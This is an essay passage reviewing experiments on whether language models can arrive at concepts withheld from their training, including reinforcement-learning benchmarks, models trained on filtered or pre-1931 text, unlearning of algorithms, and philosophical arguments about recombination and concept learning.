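For each experiment, the team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model, on 1,000 problems. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries each problem many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

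| Test | Correct before fine-tuning | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Common factors, one level harder than training | 6% | 10% |
| Rotated polygons, a trained skill on its own | 13% | about 80% |
| Pattern matching, a trained skill on its own | 6% | 22% |
| Rank of a matrix, transformative version | 70% | 40% |

Exploratory results varied by subject. The model gained 53 percentage points on harder logic puzzles, almost as much as the 61 it gained on puzzles like those in training. In geometry it gained 31 points on familiar problems but only 8 on harder ones. More training on difficult problems did not always help. After training on levels 1 to 4 of the common-factor problems, the model solved only 3 per cent of those at level 5.

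Compositional scores mostly rose by a few points or not at all. They did not improve on the combination of common factors and polynomial roots. The two best pairings gained 7.5 and 15 points, and replacing one or both skills with related ones reduced or removed the gain.

On most of the transformative tests, accuracy stayed near zero. The only notable gain was 10 points on problems about chains of circles, which the model achieved by applying the old method to the simpler cases. On the matrix test, fine-tuning lowered accuracy. The rank of a matrix is the size of the largest set of its rows in which no row can be built from the others, and the training problems taught the model to find it by step-by-step elimination. The test matrices were checkerboards of ones and zeros, which have only two different rows, so their rank is 2 at any size above 1×1.

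Each compositional and transformative test had only 20 to 50 problems. A 6-point gain could therefore mean one to three more problems solved, while the 30-point drop means at least six fewer.

The benchmark also tested four larger models from early 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and three from OpenAI and Anthropic. All four got worse as the problems got harder, and all had trouble with some of the transformative tests. Much stronger models have since replaced them, so these scores are a poor guide to current systems. Failure on a harder problem also doesn't necessarily mean that a model lacks the method. As matrices grew, for example, DeepSeek-R1 spent less of its reasoning on calculation and more on guesses, although its individual calculations became more accurate.

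### Can training supply a missing method?

OMEGA withheld methods only from fine-tuning. Counting everything and subtracting the exceptions is a standard technique, so Qwen had probably seen it in pretraining. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this problem in *RL Grokking Recipe*, which introduces OMEGA's successor, DELTA. DELTA is a set of programming tasks, some based on *Manufactoria*, a 2010 computer game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry. The team invented a new programming language for the game and wrote new puzzles. The language cannot have been in earlier training data, but the ideas behind the puzzles may have been, because the puzzles resemble finite-state machines, a standard topic in computer science.

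In one family of puzzles, the program has to accept every tape that contains a given sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, another small model, solved none of the test puzzles even with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't help, because it had no successful attempts to strengthen.

The researchers then split training into two stages. They first rewarded the model for each test case its program passed, so partly correct solutions earned some credit. After about 100 steps, they switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1 per cent for about another 450 steps, then climbed abruptly until the model solved the whole family. The same approach failed on a harder family.

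This shows that reinforcement learning can teach a small model to do something it couldn't do before. But the model trained on 742 puzzles from the same family, and rewards for partial success guided it toward full solutions. A similar reward for the sphere would score each drawing by how nearly its points were the same distance from the centre. A model trained this way might well learn to draw spheres, but the experimenter would have supplied the concept through the scoring.

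DELTA tests withheld problems separately, with programs that simulate a ball bouncing inside a polygon. The model practised six skills, such as handling a rotating container or gravity. After training, it passed 70 to 85 per cent of the basic tests but less than 10 per cent of the hardest versions. It combined skills much better than OMEGA's model did, solving 60 to 70 per cent of problems that paired skills it had never practised together, compared with almost none before training. The team's explanation is that a programmer can often combine two skills by joining two pieces of code, whereas combining two methods in mathematics may require a new line of reasoning.

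The transformative scores again stayed near zero. These tests included starting positions from which the ball repeats the same path forever. It is less clear here that the model lacked a new idea, because an accurate general simulator should also handle a ball that bounces straight up and down. The programs may have had errors that only unusual paths exposed.

### What kind of variety helps

In all of these experiments, the range of the training tasks made a large difference, and adding more tasks of the same kind could not make up for a narrow range. More than a million puzzles did not teach Barrett's network to apply a rule to the colour of shapes, and Goddard's narrow caps were still too narrow with 2,048 tasks. But variety helps only if it is relevant to the withheld task. DELTA prepared a model for the tape puzzles by training it on one of two other families of similar difficulty. Practice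 at recognising colour patterns led to near-complete success, but practice at reading the colours as binary numbers did not.

When the training data lacked a whole method or a new direction, training sometimes made the problem worse. Kwon's model learned to ignore inputs that it later needed, and training on elimination lowered Qwen's score on checkerboard matrices. An experiment with circles could cause the same problem. Suppose the training points lie at many heights, but the experimenter labels them using x² + y² alone. Height then has no effect on the label, so the data describe a cylinder, and a model that answers "cylinder" has learned exactly what the data contained. Keeping every point at height zero avoids this but brings back the zero-gradient problem.

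## Language models trained on text with a concept removed

OMEGA withheld its methods only from fine-tuning. A stricter experiment removes the concept before any training. The experimenter picks an idea, tries to delete every passage that states it, trains a language model from random weights on the remaining text, and gives it prompts to which the idea would be a good answer. If the model produces the idea, either it put the idea together from other material or the deletion missed a passage. The main difficulty is telling these two explanations apart.

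In an online discussion about AI and new concepts, one commenter proposed that a large AI company use one of its models to remove every mention of negative numbers from its training text, train a new model on the rest, and see whether the new model could come up with the concept. Training a large model from scratch to test one deleted idea is very expensive, so the experiments below use small models, old books or partial deletions.

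### Astronomy without Copernicus

In *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models*, De Bernardis (2026) chose heliocentrism, the view that the Earth and the other planets circle the Sun. Medieval astronomers already knew of the Sun, the planets and the idea of an orbit, so heliocentrism requires only a new rule about which bodies orbit which.

Too little astronomy text survives from before Copernicus to teach a model English. De Bernardis therefore began with 2,851 documents from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, including fairly recent literature and history. He left out works catalogued as science or astronomy, then used keywords to delete passages about Copernicus, Galileo, the Earth's orbit and related ideas. He trained a network with 110 million weights on this general text to produce Model A, then trained it further on four parts astronomy to one part general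 text to produce Model B. The astronomy came from English translations of works such as Ptolemy's *Almagest*, Aristotle's *De Caelo* and Sacrobosco's *Sphaera Mundi*, and the same keyword filter removed modern translators' notes.

Each model then completed each of 112 unfinished sentences 15 times. De Bernardis wrote the sentences in an old-fashioned style and avoided any hint of heliocentrism. Some were about how the planets sometimes stop and move backwards across the sky for weeks or months. A moving Earth explains this well for the outer planets, because the Earth overtakes them. Claude Haiku 4.5, a modern language model, labelled the 1,680 completions from each model.

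| Label | Model A (general text) | Model B (astronomy added) |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the Earth moving | 8.3% | 5.7% |
| Clearly asserts that it moves | 4.2% | 3.3% |
| Develops the idea of a moving Earth or a central Sun | 5.1% | 4.0% |
| Geocentric | 3.3% | 1.9% |
| Ambiguous | 41.0% | 54.8% |

About 94 per cent of the completions were only partly coherent. In one, Model B began with Saturn retiring to the north in Leo and then wrote that "the whole earth moves on its axis, and revolves naturally about one center". The judge labelled this heliocentric, but an Earth that spins on its axis could still be at the centre of the universe. The astronomy texts mainly affected style. Model B used phrases such as "it seems" and "according to" much more often than Model A, and its completions were clearly geocentric even less often.

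De Bernardis reasons that if the filter worked, mentions of a moving Earth must come from recombining other material. He also takes the low rate of mentions as a sign that the filter worked. The evidence fits leakage at least as well. Model A's training data contained no astronomy texts, yet the model mentioned a moving Earth more often than Model B. About four-fifths of its mentions came in response to direct questions. The rate was 27.4 per cent for those questions and 3.8 per cent for the astronomy prompts, where a moving Earth would have explained something. Leakage could also have come from ancient texts. Ptolemy argues against a spinning Earth, and Aristotle reports the Pythagorean view that the Earth circles a central fire. Unless the filter caught those passages, Model B's training data included a moving Earth as an opinion to reject.

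The paper concludes that the experiment doesn't show whether a model can reason its way to heliocentrism, because a model of this size, trained on roughly 30 million tokens (words or pieces of words), cannot sustain an argument over several sentences.

### Fine-tuning a model that already knew

To get more coherent output, De Bernardis took Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion weights that was already trained on modern text, and fine-tuned it on the same astronomy texts. His method, QLoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. He used the same prompts, with five completions each, and had the judge label the type of explanation separately from the position it supported. An explanation counted as premodern if it relied on things like celestial spheres and epicycles, the small circles that ancient Greek astronomers added to planetary orbits.

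| | Before fine-tuning | After 500 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geocentric | 8.2% | 14.6% | 15.9% |
| Heliocentric | 21.4% | 5.0% | 2.7% |
| Premodern explanation | 35.2% | 64.5% | 65.4% |
| Geocentric, among premodern answers | 24.3% | 22.7% | 23.5% |
| Heliocentric, among premodern answers | 12.7% | 3.9% | 2.2% |

Since geocentric answers almost never came without a premodern explanation, their overall rate is roughly a product:

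$$P(\text{geocentric}) \approx P(\text{geocentric} \mid \text{premodern}) \times P(\text{premodern})$$

After 1,000 steps this gives 0.235 × 0.654, or about 15 per cent. The first factor hardly changed during fine-tuning, while the second nearly doubled. (Another table puts the premodern share before fine-tuning at 30.9 per cent, which makes little difference.) De Bernardis concludes that fine-tuning mostly made Qwen answer like a medieval astronomer more often, and that those answers were no more likely to be geocentric than before. A stricter definition of "premodern" gave the same pattern, with 32 per cent of such answers geocentric before fine-tuning and 33 per cent after.

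The split between style and position is less clear for heliocentrism, because fine-tuning also changed what the model asserted in the premodern style. The heliocentric share of premodern answers fell from 12.7 to 2.2 per cent, mostly because more answers took no clear position rather than because more asserted geocentrism.

None of this can test discovery, because Qwen's original training almost certainly covered modern astronomy. After 1,000 steps, one completion still attributed the Sun's yearly path to the motion of the Earth, and nobody could tell whether the model had worked this out or remembered it. Fine-tuning changes how often a model uses different parts of what it has learned, but doesn't delete any of them. A general image model fine-tuned only on flat shapes would have the same problem.

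### Stopping the clock in 1911

Filtering training text by date requires a single rule instead of thousands of decisions about individual passages. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as saying that if it did, "that would be AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

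Much of the theory of general relativity was already in print by 1911. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905 and, two years later, the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. Riemann's geometry of curved spaces dated from 1854. The missing step was still very large, but a model trained on these works would have far more relevant information than someone who has seen only circles. It would also need to read German, the language of most of these papers, but the largest period models so far were trained mainly on English.

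*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests giving a system the observations available before relativity, along with consistency requirements, and checking whether it invents principles similar to relativity's. The paper points out that if systems could rediscover withheld theories but produced no comparable advance in today's physics, part of the problem might be that the remaining theories are too complex or too hard to test.

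Several groups have trained models on old text. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which was trained on 54 billion tokens of English published between 1700 and 1913. Nearly 98 per cent of that text came from books in Harvard's library. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) reports training on 260 billion tokens from before 1931, including newspapers, patents and scientific journals. Smaller projects include GPT-1900, the London-based TimeCapsuleLLM, and Mr. Chatterbox, a model of Victorian English. A team of economic historians has trained the Ranke-4B family of models, with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946.

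To check for leakage, Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines, dated from 1700 to 2025. They measured how well each model predicted the event descriptions, in bits per byte of text, where higher scores mean worse predictions. The period models' scores rose for events around the cutoff date and stayed higher for later ones, while a modern model's scores stayed flat. The team then asked the models about 1,744 of the events. For events before the cutoff, the table gives the share for which a model supplied the right year and some further correct information. For later events, it gives the share for which a model supplied any correct information that wasn't in the question.

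| Model | Weights | Period of the text | Earlier events recalled | Later events leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1800–1875 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.34 billion | 1837–1899 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | to 1900 | 5.6% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1700–1913 | 6.2% | 0.6% |
| Talkie | 13 billion | to 1930 | 34.5% | 0.9% |

Finding no leakage means little if a model can recall almost no facts. TimeCapsuleLLM, for example, recalled no events from before or after its cutoff. Talkie is the best at recalling facts from its own period and has the most visible leakage. Luo and colleagues expect leakage to get worse as period models get larger.

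Some of the leaks have mundane causes. Information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 had leaked into TypewriterLM. Luo and colleagues traced both leaks to volumes of long-running series that the library catalogue dated by the year the series began. TimeCapsuleLLM sometimes writes "Digitized by Google". An earlier version of Talkie described Franklin Roosevelt's legislation, and the current one contains some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues call models of this kind "contamination-free by construction", but their own examples contradict this. They also found that modern software for transcribing scanned pages tends to insert modern facts into old books.

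Teaching a period model to answer questions can also leak modern material into it. Levine and colleagues used the language model Claude to grade Talkie's answers, and after this training the earlier version answered in bulleted lists. GPT-1900 was trained on answers that modern models had written freely. For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues accepted an answer only if its words, apart from a short list of function words such as "the" and "this", came from a passage published before 1914. This keeps out modern vocabulary, though a modern model still wrote the questions for the first thousand examples.

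### What the period models have done so far

Levine and colleagues raise Hassabis's question but don't report a test of it. They tested whether models trained on text from before digital computers could learn to program. Each prompt contained several example Python functions, and the models had 100 attempts at each new problem. They did far worse than models trained on the web, but improved slowly with size. Every correct program was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. Talkie's best-known success was a function that decodes a simple cipher. The prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and Talkie copied it but changed the plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that Talkie understands inverse functions. The change is sensible, but it is so small that Talkie could also have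 found it by trial and error in 100 attempts.

*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* describes Machina Mirabilis, the project that produced GPT-1900, as a recent attempt at a test like the one Hassabis proposed. According to the model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, reinforcement learning trained one version to explain why nineteenth-century physics fails to account for observations such as radioactive decay and the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. That version reached a physics score of 0.58, and the card recommends a later version as better. But somebody had to choose these observations, and they are the ones that turned out to matter. The reward also has to favour good explanations over bad ones, so it can pass on some of the physics missing from the training text, just as a reward for equal distances would reveal the sphere. According to another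 card, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard GPT-1900 includes some data from after 1900, so the project also trained a stricter version. A sister model, *GPT-1905*, was trained on about 40 billion tokens of text that stops just before special relativity.

All of these models are weak, which limits what one can conclude from their failures. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most sensible of four continuations of a short text, Talkie scored 49.8 per cent, slightly above the 48.8 of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with about an eighth as many weights. TypewriterLM scored 36.1. The test's modern wording accounts for part of the gap. When Luo and colleagues rewrote suitable questions in the style of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2 to 40.0, while that of a modern model, Qwen3-4B, fell from 66.2 to 54.0. A physics problem in modern wording could therefore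 make a period model look less able than it is. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would be a fairer candidate for the 1911 test, but still much less capable than current systems.

### Deleting a piece of grammar

Researchers can remove a grammatical construction from training text more cleanly than a concept from physics, because a program can find nearly every sentence that contains the construction. In *Filtered Corpus Training* (2024), Patil and colleagues removed sentences containing particular constructions, trained language models on the remaining text, and tested whether the models could still tell correct uses of those constructions from incorrect ones. Both types of network did surprisingly well, apparently by using indirect evidence from the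 remaining sentences.

In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (2024), Misra and Mahowald removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" from a training text about as large as the amount of language a person meets while growing up. These phrases are unusual because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. Models trained on the remaining text still scored the correct phrases higher than scrambled versions such as "a five beautiful days", though less reliably than models that had seen the construction. To find out what these models had learned from, the researchers also removed or altered related constructions, such as "a few days". The results suggest that the models had been generalising from those.

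This experiment is rare in showing both that models recovered a deleted pattern and which remaining text helped them do so. But "a few days" already combines "a" with a plural noun, so the deleted pattern is closely related to one the models had seen. Misra and Mahowald also found that more varied input improved learning. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports a related result for facts. In two families of models, a higher share of facts that occur only once in the training data led to more discoveries.

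*Nothing from Something* (Zeng, Griffiths and Lake, 2026) tested whether models about the size of GPT-2 could arrive at zero from simple arithmetic, which is closer to the commenter's proposal about negative numbers. None could do so without examples of zero, whether or not they had first been trained on ordinary language. Tens or hundreds of examples improved their performance substantially, and models with language training needed about half as many. Language training may have helped because everyday words like "none", "nothing" and "empty" carry much of the idea of zero without the number.

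Evidence for a fact can also be spread across many training sentences, none of which reveals it alone. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned language models on statements of the distance between known cities and a city identified only by a code name. If the city is 340 kilometres from London and 880 from Berlin, it lies at one of the two points where circles with those radii around London and Berlin cross, and a third distance determines which. The model could then say that the city was Paris, although no training sentence had said so and the prompt contained no distances. In other tests, models learned whether a coin was biased from individual tosses, and what a function did from pairs of inputs and outputs. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and with more complex structures.

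Treutlein's experiment suggests that deleting only explicit statements of a fact may not be enough, since a model may infer the fact from what remains. The experiment is weaker evidence about whether models can form new concepts, because these models already knew Paris and where it lies and only had to work out that a new label referred to it.

### Making a trained model forget

Because training from scratch is expensive, some researchers instead try to remove a concept from a trained model, which is called unlearning. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried this with 20 well-known algorithms. They rewarded each model for readable answers that revealed nothing about the chosen algorithm. Then they gave the model a programming problem that required the algorithm or an equally fast one, and allowed repeated attempts with feedback.

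Without hints, nine of the 20 algorithms were not recovered by any of the three models. One of the nine was Strassen's method, which multiplies two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of the usual eight. The models recovered Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds shortest routes by always extending the shortest one found so far, in 9 to 88 per cent of attempts, depending on the model. The problem asked for a new method and stated the speed it had to reach, so the models produced the algorithm on request. With step-by-step hints, two of the models recovered every algorithm at least once, and one solved the Strassen problem in 88 per cent of attempts. The models could evidently carry out most of the methods once somebody had described them.

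Zhao and colleagues treat the recovery rate as an approximate upper limit on what the models could invent, because any knowledge that survived the unlearning would only help them. That is reasonable for the successes, since Dijkstra's algorithm was also the one the models had forgotten least completely. But unlearning can damage other abilities, and then the rate is too low. Gemma-4-12B scored 82.2 per cent on a mathematics competition before unlearning a method for reversing a text-scrambling procedure, and 45.6 per cent afterwards. It never recovered that method without hints. Damage can't explain every failure, though, because Qwen3-4B-Thinking failed on the same algorithm with its mathematical ability almost intact.

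In a separate test, the team left the models' knowledge intact but prevented them from writing the algorithms' names. Success rates fell by an average of 23 percentage points, apparently because the models used the names to retrieve methods they had memorised. A model's failure to write a solution is therefore weak evidence that its training lacked the idea, and a deletion that targets names can look more thorough than it is.

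### How much to delete

A language model can sometimes recognise a concept even after the names associated with it have been replaced. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a model pairs of rival explanations from the history of science and asked which one reinterpreted the existing theory. The model was right 87 per cent of the time with the original names and about half the time, no better than guessing, with them replaced. For relativity, however, it chose correctly in all 12 trials even without the names, probably because it recognised the formula.

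A concept is also connected to other concepts, and an online exchange about angular momentum shows where that leads. One participant said it would be impressive if a model could answer questions about angular momentum after training on text without any mention of it. The text could keep momentum and rotation, just not this combination of them. Another thought that a good reasoning model would manage it. Given enough suitable problems, it would notice that the same quantity kept turning up:

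$$L = r \times p$$

Here r is an object's position relative to a chosen point, p is its momentum, and × is the cross product, which multiplies the distance by the part of the momentum at right angles to it. The first participant largely agreed, but then began to doubt that the experiment was well defined. The participant asked whether the cross product should be removed too, along with every later idea whose definition uses angular momentum. A model might not need the cross product, since physicists had worked out much of the theory of angular momentum before anyone had developed that operation explicitly. The participant concluded that most concepts are spread out over a long history and have no sharp boundary that would show what to remove.

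Astronomy illustrates the difficulty. In January the Earth is about 147.1 million kilometres from the Sun and moves at 30.29 kilometres per second. In July it is 152.1 million kilometres away and moves at 29.29 kilometres per second. Distance times speed is about 4,456 million square kilometres per second in January and 4,455 million in July, because the Earth's angular momentum stays the same. Kepler expressed this in 1609 as the rule that a line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. The censor can delete Kepler's rule and lose a central piece of astronomy, or keep it and leave the conservation of angular momentum in the text under another name.

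*Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes removing a target's "forget-closure", which it defines as the target itself, every paraphrase, any intermediate result that entails it, and any chain of reasoning from which someone could reconstruct it. This prevents leakage, but taken literally it also prevents a model from deriving the target by valid steps from the remaining text, because those steps would be a chain of reasoning that should have been removed too. The model could then reach the target only by guessing beyond what the text implies.

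A more practical definition in *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) measures how much each training example helps. One trains the model with and without the example and compares how well it reproduces the target:

$$\Delta_j = M(f) - M(f^{(-j)})$$

M is the measure of recovery, f the model trained on everything, and f^(−j) the model trained without example j. An example goes on the deletion list if removing it lowers recovery by more than a small threshold. Retraining the model for every example would take too much compute, so the paper approximates this procedure. Even the exact procedure could miss a hint that appears in two documents, since removing only one of them makes no difference to recovery.

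A list of forbidden words for the sphere would start with "sphere", "ball", "globe" and "orb", and would also have to cover bubbles, marbles, oranges and planets. Filtering out "ball" and "globe" would also remove text about formal dances and the Globe Theatre in London. The formulas for a sphere's volume (4πr³/3) and surface area (4πr²) would have to go too, as would the equation for its shape (x² + y² + z² = r²). Latitude and longitude presuppose a globe. Even the rule that a lamp looks a quarter as bright from twice as far away depends on light spreading over a sphere with four times the surface area.

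The hardest decision is whether to delete the formula for distance in space, √(x² + y² + z²). If the text keeps it along with the definition of a circle, the model only has to apply that definition to points with three coordinates. Deleting the formula may not be enough, because a model could derive it by applying Pythagoras's theorem twice to a box. If a room's floor measures 3 by 4 metres, the floor's diagonal is 5 metres. If the room is 12 metres high, the distance from a bottom corner to the opposite top corner is 13 metres, since 5² + 12² = 13². Anyone removing the concept thoroughly would therefore also delete the diagonals of boxes, and eventually everything about how height combines with length and width. The model would then have no more basis for answering "sphere" than "cylinder" or "cone".

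Misra and Mahowald's approach does not require choosing a single boundary. An experimenter could train a series of models, the first without only the word "sphere" and its synonyms, the next also without the formulas, and the next also without the distance rule. The experimenter could then find the deletion after which the models no longer recover the concept of a sphere. This would be practical with small models and a limited text about shapes.

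## The claim that networks only recombine, and what current systems have produced

Researchers have trained weak models on filtered or historical text, so a stronger model might succeed where these failed. Heninger doubts that strength is the problem. In *Increasing the Span of the Set of Ideas*, he argues that neural networks can only recombine what is in their training data, while people sometimes add an idea that no recombination would have produced. On this view, a network trained only on circles can reach the concept of a sphere only if its training data already contained the ideas needed to form it.

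### The span of a set of ideas

Heninger takes the word "span" from linear algebra. The span of a set of vectors is everything one can make by multiplying them by numbers and adding the results. The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), for example, span the plane z = 0, and no combination of them reaches a point outside it. By analogy, the span of a set of ideas contains all recombinations of those ideas or their parts.

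Heninger claims that people can enlarge the span and that neural networks can't. His argument about people, which doesn't depend on any theory of the brain, is that there were once no thoughts and now there are many, so some organism must have had a thought that didn't recombine earlier ones. This shows that the span grew, but not that individual minds made it grow. Natural selection, which works by changing and testing genes, could account for much of the growth.

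Heninger argues that because each layer of a network just combines the outputs of the one before, the final output depends only on the network's design, its training data, the current input and sometimes a random number generator. He expects networks to become much better than people at recombining these things, but never to produce anything that isn't a combination of them.

The analogy with vectors is weakest at the activation function. Weighted sums stay inside the span of their inputs, but ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), which is not a multiple of (1, −1). Heninger allows that recombining ideas may not work like adding vectors. But if "recombination" covers any calculation on the inputs, whatever a brain does with its inputs seems to count too. He notes that real neurons have complicated internal dynamics and connect in loops, so the same input can lead to different outputs. But a random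 number generator's output also varies, and he treats the generator as just another input.

### Six predictions

Heninger made his view more precise by listing inventions that he would be surprised to see from an AI system by 2050.

| What the system learns from | What it would not invent |
|---|---|
| Text in a single language | A new language |
| Images paired with words | Grammar |
| Images that contain no text | Writing |
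| Photographs and naturalistic art | Cubism |
| Data, fitted with classical theories of physics | Quantum mechanics |
| Proofs in Euclidean geometry | Hyperbolic geometry |

In Euclidean geometry, exactly one line through a point not on a given line is parallel to it, while in hyperbolic geometry more than one is. General-purpose models can't be used to test this prediction, because their training text almost certainly covers both geometries. The language prediction has the same problem on a smaller scale. Heninger notes that most collections of text in one language contain samples of others, which an experimenter would have to remove.

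Heninger's main evidence that people can do such things is Nicaraguan Sign Language. Until the late 1970s, deaf people in Nicaragua had little contact with each other, and each typically had a few hundred signs to use with family and friends. In 1977 the government opened a school for deaf children, with 40 pupils at first and 400 by 1983. The teachers tried and failed to teach lip-reading. By 1986 the pupils had a language of their own, with verb conjugation and some very unusual grammatical constructions. He argues that a few hundred children couldn't have found grammar in less than a decade by searching through possible gestures, so they must have used another ability.

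The speed rules out a blind search, but not one that starts with strong preferences. Evolution may have given children an inductive bias towards grammar, in which case they began with much more than a few hundred signs. Heninger himself sketches how group selection might have produced grammar over millions of years, though he says nobody knows whether this happened. He also mentions that children who grow up with almost no human contact don't invent languages. Unlike a model that learns to predict a fixed body of text, the pupils had classmates to talk to and a reason to talk.

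### Chess and the choice of building blocks

Heninger acknowledges that chess programs seem to be a counterexample. Strong programs advanced the pawn on the edge of the board in the middle of the game more often than grandmasters did, and grandmasters later adopted the plan. He replies that the programs recombined moves rather than inventing a strategy, because they calculate so many sequences of moves that they can find a good one without a strategic idea. He predicts that a program that relied only on strategic judgement would only recombine strategies in its training data, but he doubts that anyone can test this, because strategy and calculation may not be separable. Programs that learn by playing against themselves make the test even harder, since whatever they find by calculation becomes part of their training data.

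His reply means that the same plan can be new relative to known strategies and old relative to legal moves. The same applies to his other examples. A cubist painting is an arrangement of pixels. Euclid based his geometry on five postulates, so a program that negates each in turn has only five candidates to consider, one of which leads to hyperbolic geometry. It is harder to recognise that the result is consistent and worth studying. For about two thousand years, mathematicians tried instead to prove the parallel postulate from the others.

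Ord describes a similar case in evolution. Three billion years ago all life was single-celled, and no mixture of the bodies that existed then would have had eyes or wings. But evolution works on bodies indirectly, through DNA. Mutations change, insert or delete letters in DNA, and a long enough series of them can in theory reach any sequence, so evolution could specify new kinds of bodies. It could find the good ones because the environment tested each one.

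If any invention counts as recombination once someone has found small enough building blocks, then no result could refute Heninger's general claim. He recognizes this problem and answers that for many inventions, nobody can identify a suitable larger set to search, or the set is too large. This gives the claim some content again, but changes it from a claim about what networks can express to one about what they can find in a reasonable time. How much a network can find depends on how well it narrows the search, which could improve with training. His six predictions are easier to refute because each names the training material and the result. The judges would still have to agree beforehand not to explain away a success as a new arrangement of pixels or logical symbols.

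### Can anyone learn a new concept?

Fodor, whose conditions for having a concept Lovering and Pavlick turned into tests, had earlier argued that nobody can learn a radically new concept, people included. Clatterbuck and Gentry, in *Learning incommensurate concepts*, set out his argument in steps that one can paraphrase as follows:

1. Suppose a learner can't define a certain concept using the concepts it already has.
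2. All learning consists of confirming hypotheses.
3. To learn the concept, the learner must therefore confirm a hypothesis about what it means.
4. To confirm a hypothesis, the learner must first be able to represent it.
5. Without a definition, the learner can't represent this one, so it can't learn the concept.

A learner that already has "point", "distance" and "three dimensions" can define a sphere, so it can learn the concept even if Fodor's argument is right, but a learner with no notion of a third dimension can't state the hypothesis. Fodor thought that concepts like "doorknob" have no definition, and he accepted the odd consequence that people must have them from birth or acquire them in some way other than rational learning.

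His argument is a problem for Heninger as well as for networks. If it is sound, people can't learn concepts outside the span of their existing ideas either. If it fails because some learning is not hypothesis testing, networks might be capable of that kind of learning too.

The psychologist Susan Carey rejects the premise about hypotheses. In her account, which she calls bootstrapping, a child first learns how some new words relate to each other and only later what they mean. Clatterbuck and Gentry illustrate part of this with the philosopher Ned Block's first physics course. A student who meets "force equals mass times acceleration" may understand none of the three terms but still learns that, for a given force, more mass means less acceleration. The student can then look for ideas that fit this pattern. The philosopher Georges Rey objects that the learner must already be able to represent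 the pattern to notice that an idea fits it.

Willard Van Orman Quine proposed instead that people are born with a sense of which things are similar. We can picture this sense as a space in which similar colours lie close together. A child learns "yellow" by finding the boundaries of a region in that space, without needing a definition. However, if the space never changes, the child can learn only concepts that correspond to simple regions of it, and Fodor's problem returns. Stephen Laurence and Eric Margolis therefore suggest that the space may change, including its number of dimensions.

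Clatterbuck and Gentry look to machine learning for ways in which this could happen. In one of their examples, points of type A lie near the centre of a plane and points of type B surround them, so no straight line can separate the two types. The learner then adds a new feature:

$$z = x^2 + y^2$$

If the A points are half a unit from the centre and the B points are two units from it, their values of z are 0.25 and 4, and a straight cut at z = 1 separates them. The new feature is also the left side of the circle's equation. Principal component analysis is a second example. It combines features that vary together into a single new one. Applied to the heights and weights of people and giraffes, it produces a feature that could be called "bulk", and a learner given only bulk cannot recover height and weight separately.

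Fodor could reply that the learner defined z in terms of x and y, which it already had. Clatterbuck and Gentry accept that adding z may be mathematically equivalent to drawing a circular boundary in the old plane. But they think adding z makes a difference afterwards, because the learner treats it as a basic feature when it forms its next concepts.

This is a good reply to Fodor, but it doesn't get a learner from the circle to the sphere. Both methods build new features from quantities that vary in the data. Principal component analysis keeps the directions in which the data vary most, so if every training point has a height of zero, it discards the height direction first.

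### A conjecture about distances in the plane

Ord argued that AI systems lacked this kind of creativity, partly on the grounds that in 2024 no foundation models (large general-purpose models) seemed to have produced new results in mathematics or science. That evidence is out of date. Epoch AI, an organisation that measures AI progress, writes in *About FrontierMath* (2026) that AI systems have provided an "existence proof" that they can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics.

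Its example is the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős used a square grid. If the spacing is 1/5, a step of 3/5 across and 4/5 up has length 1, and so do eleven other steps, so a point well inside the grid has 12 neighbours at distance 1. With a spacing of 1/65, it has 36. But the finer grid needs 169 times as many points to cover the same area and has only three times as many neighbours per point. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that the maximum number of pairs grows more slowly than n^(1+ε) for any fixed ε above zero.

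In May 2026, OpenAI published a disproof by an unreleased model. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, checked and simplified it. Their version starts with a regular lattice of points in a space with f complex coordinates, each of which is a plane of its own. They choose the lattice so that many steps between its points have length 1 in every coordinate at once. Keeping only one coordinate projects the lattice onto an ordinary plane, where these steps still have length 1. If there are at most b^f points, and twice the number of unit pairs is at least a^f, with a > b > 1, then

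$$\text{pairs} \ge \tfrac12\, n^{\log a/\log b}$$

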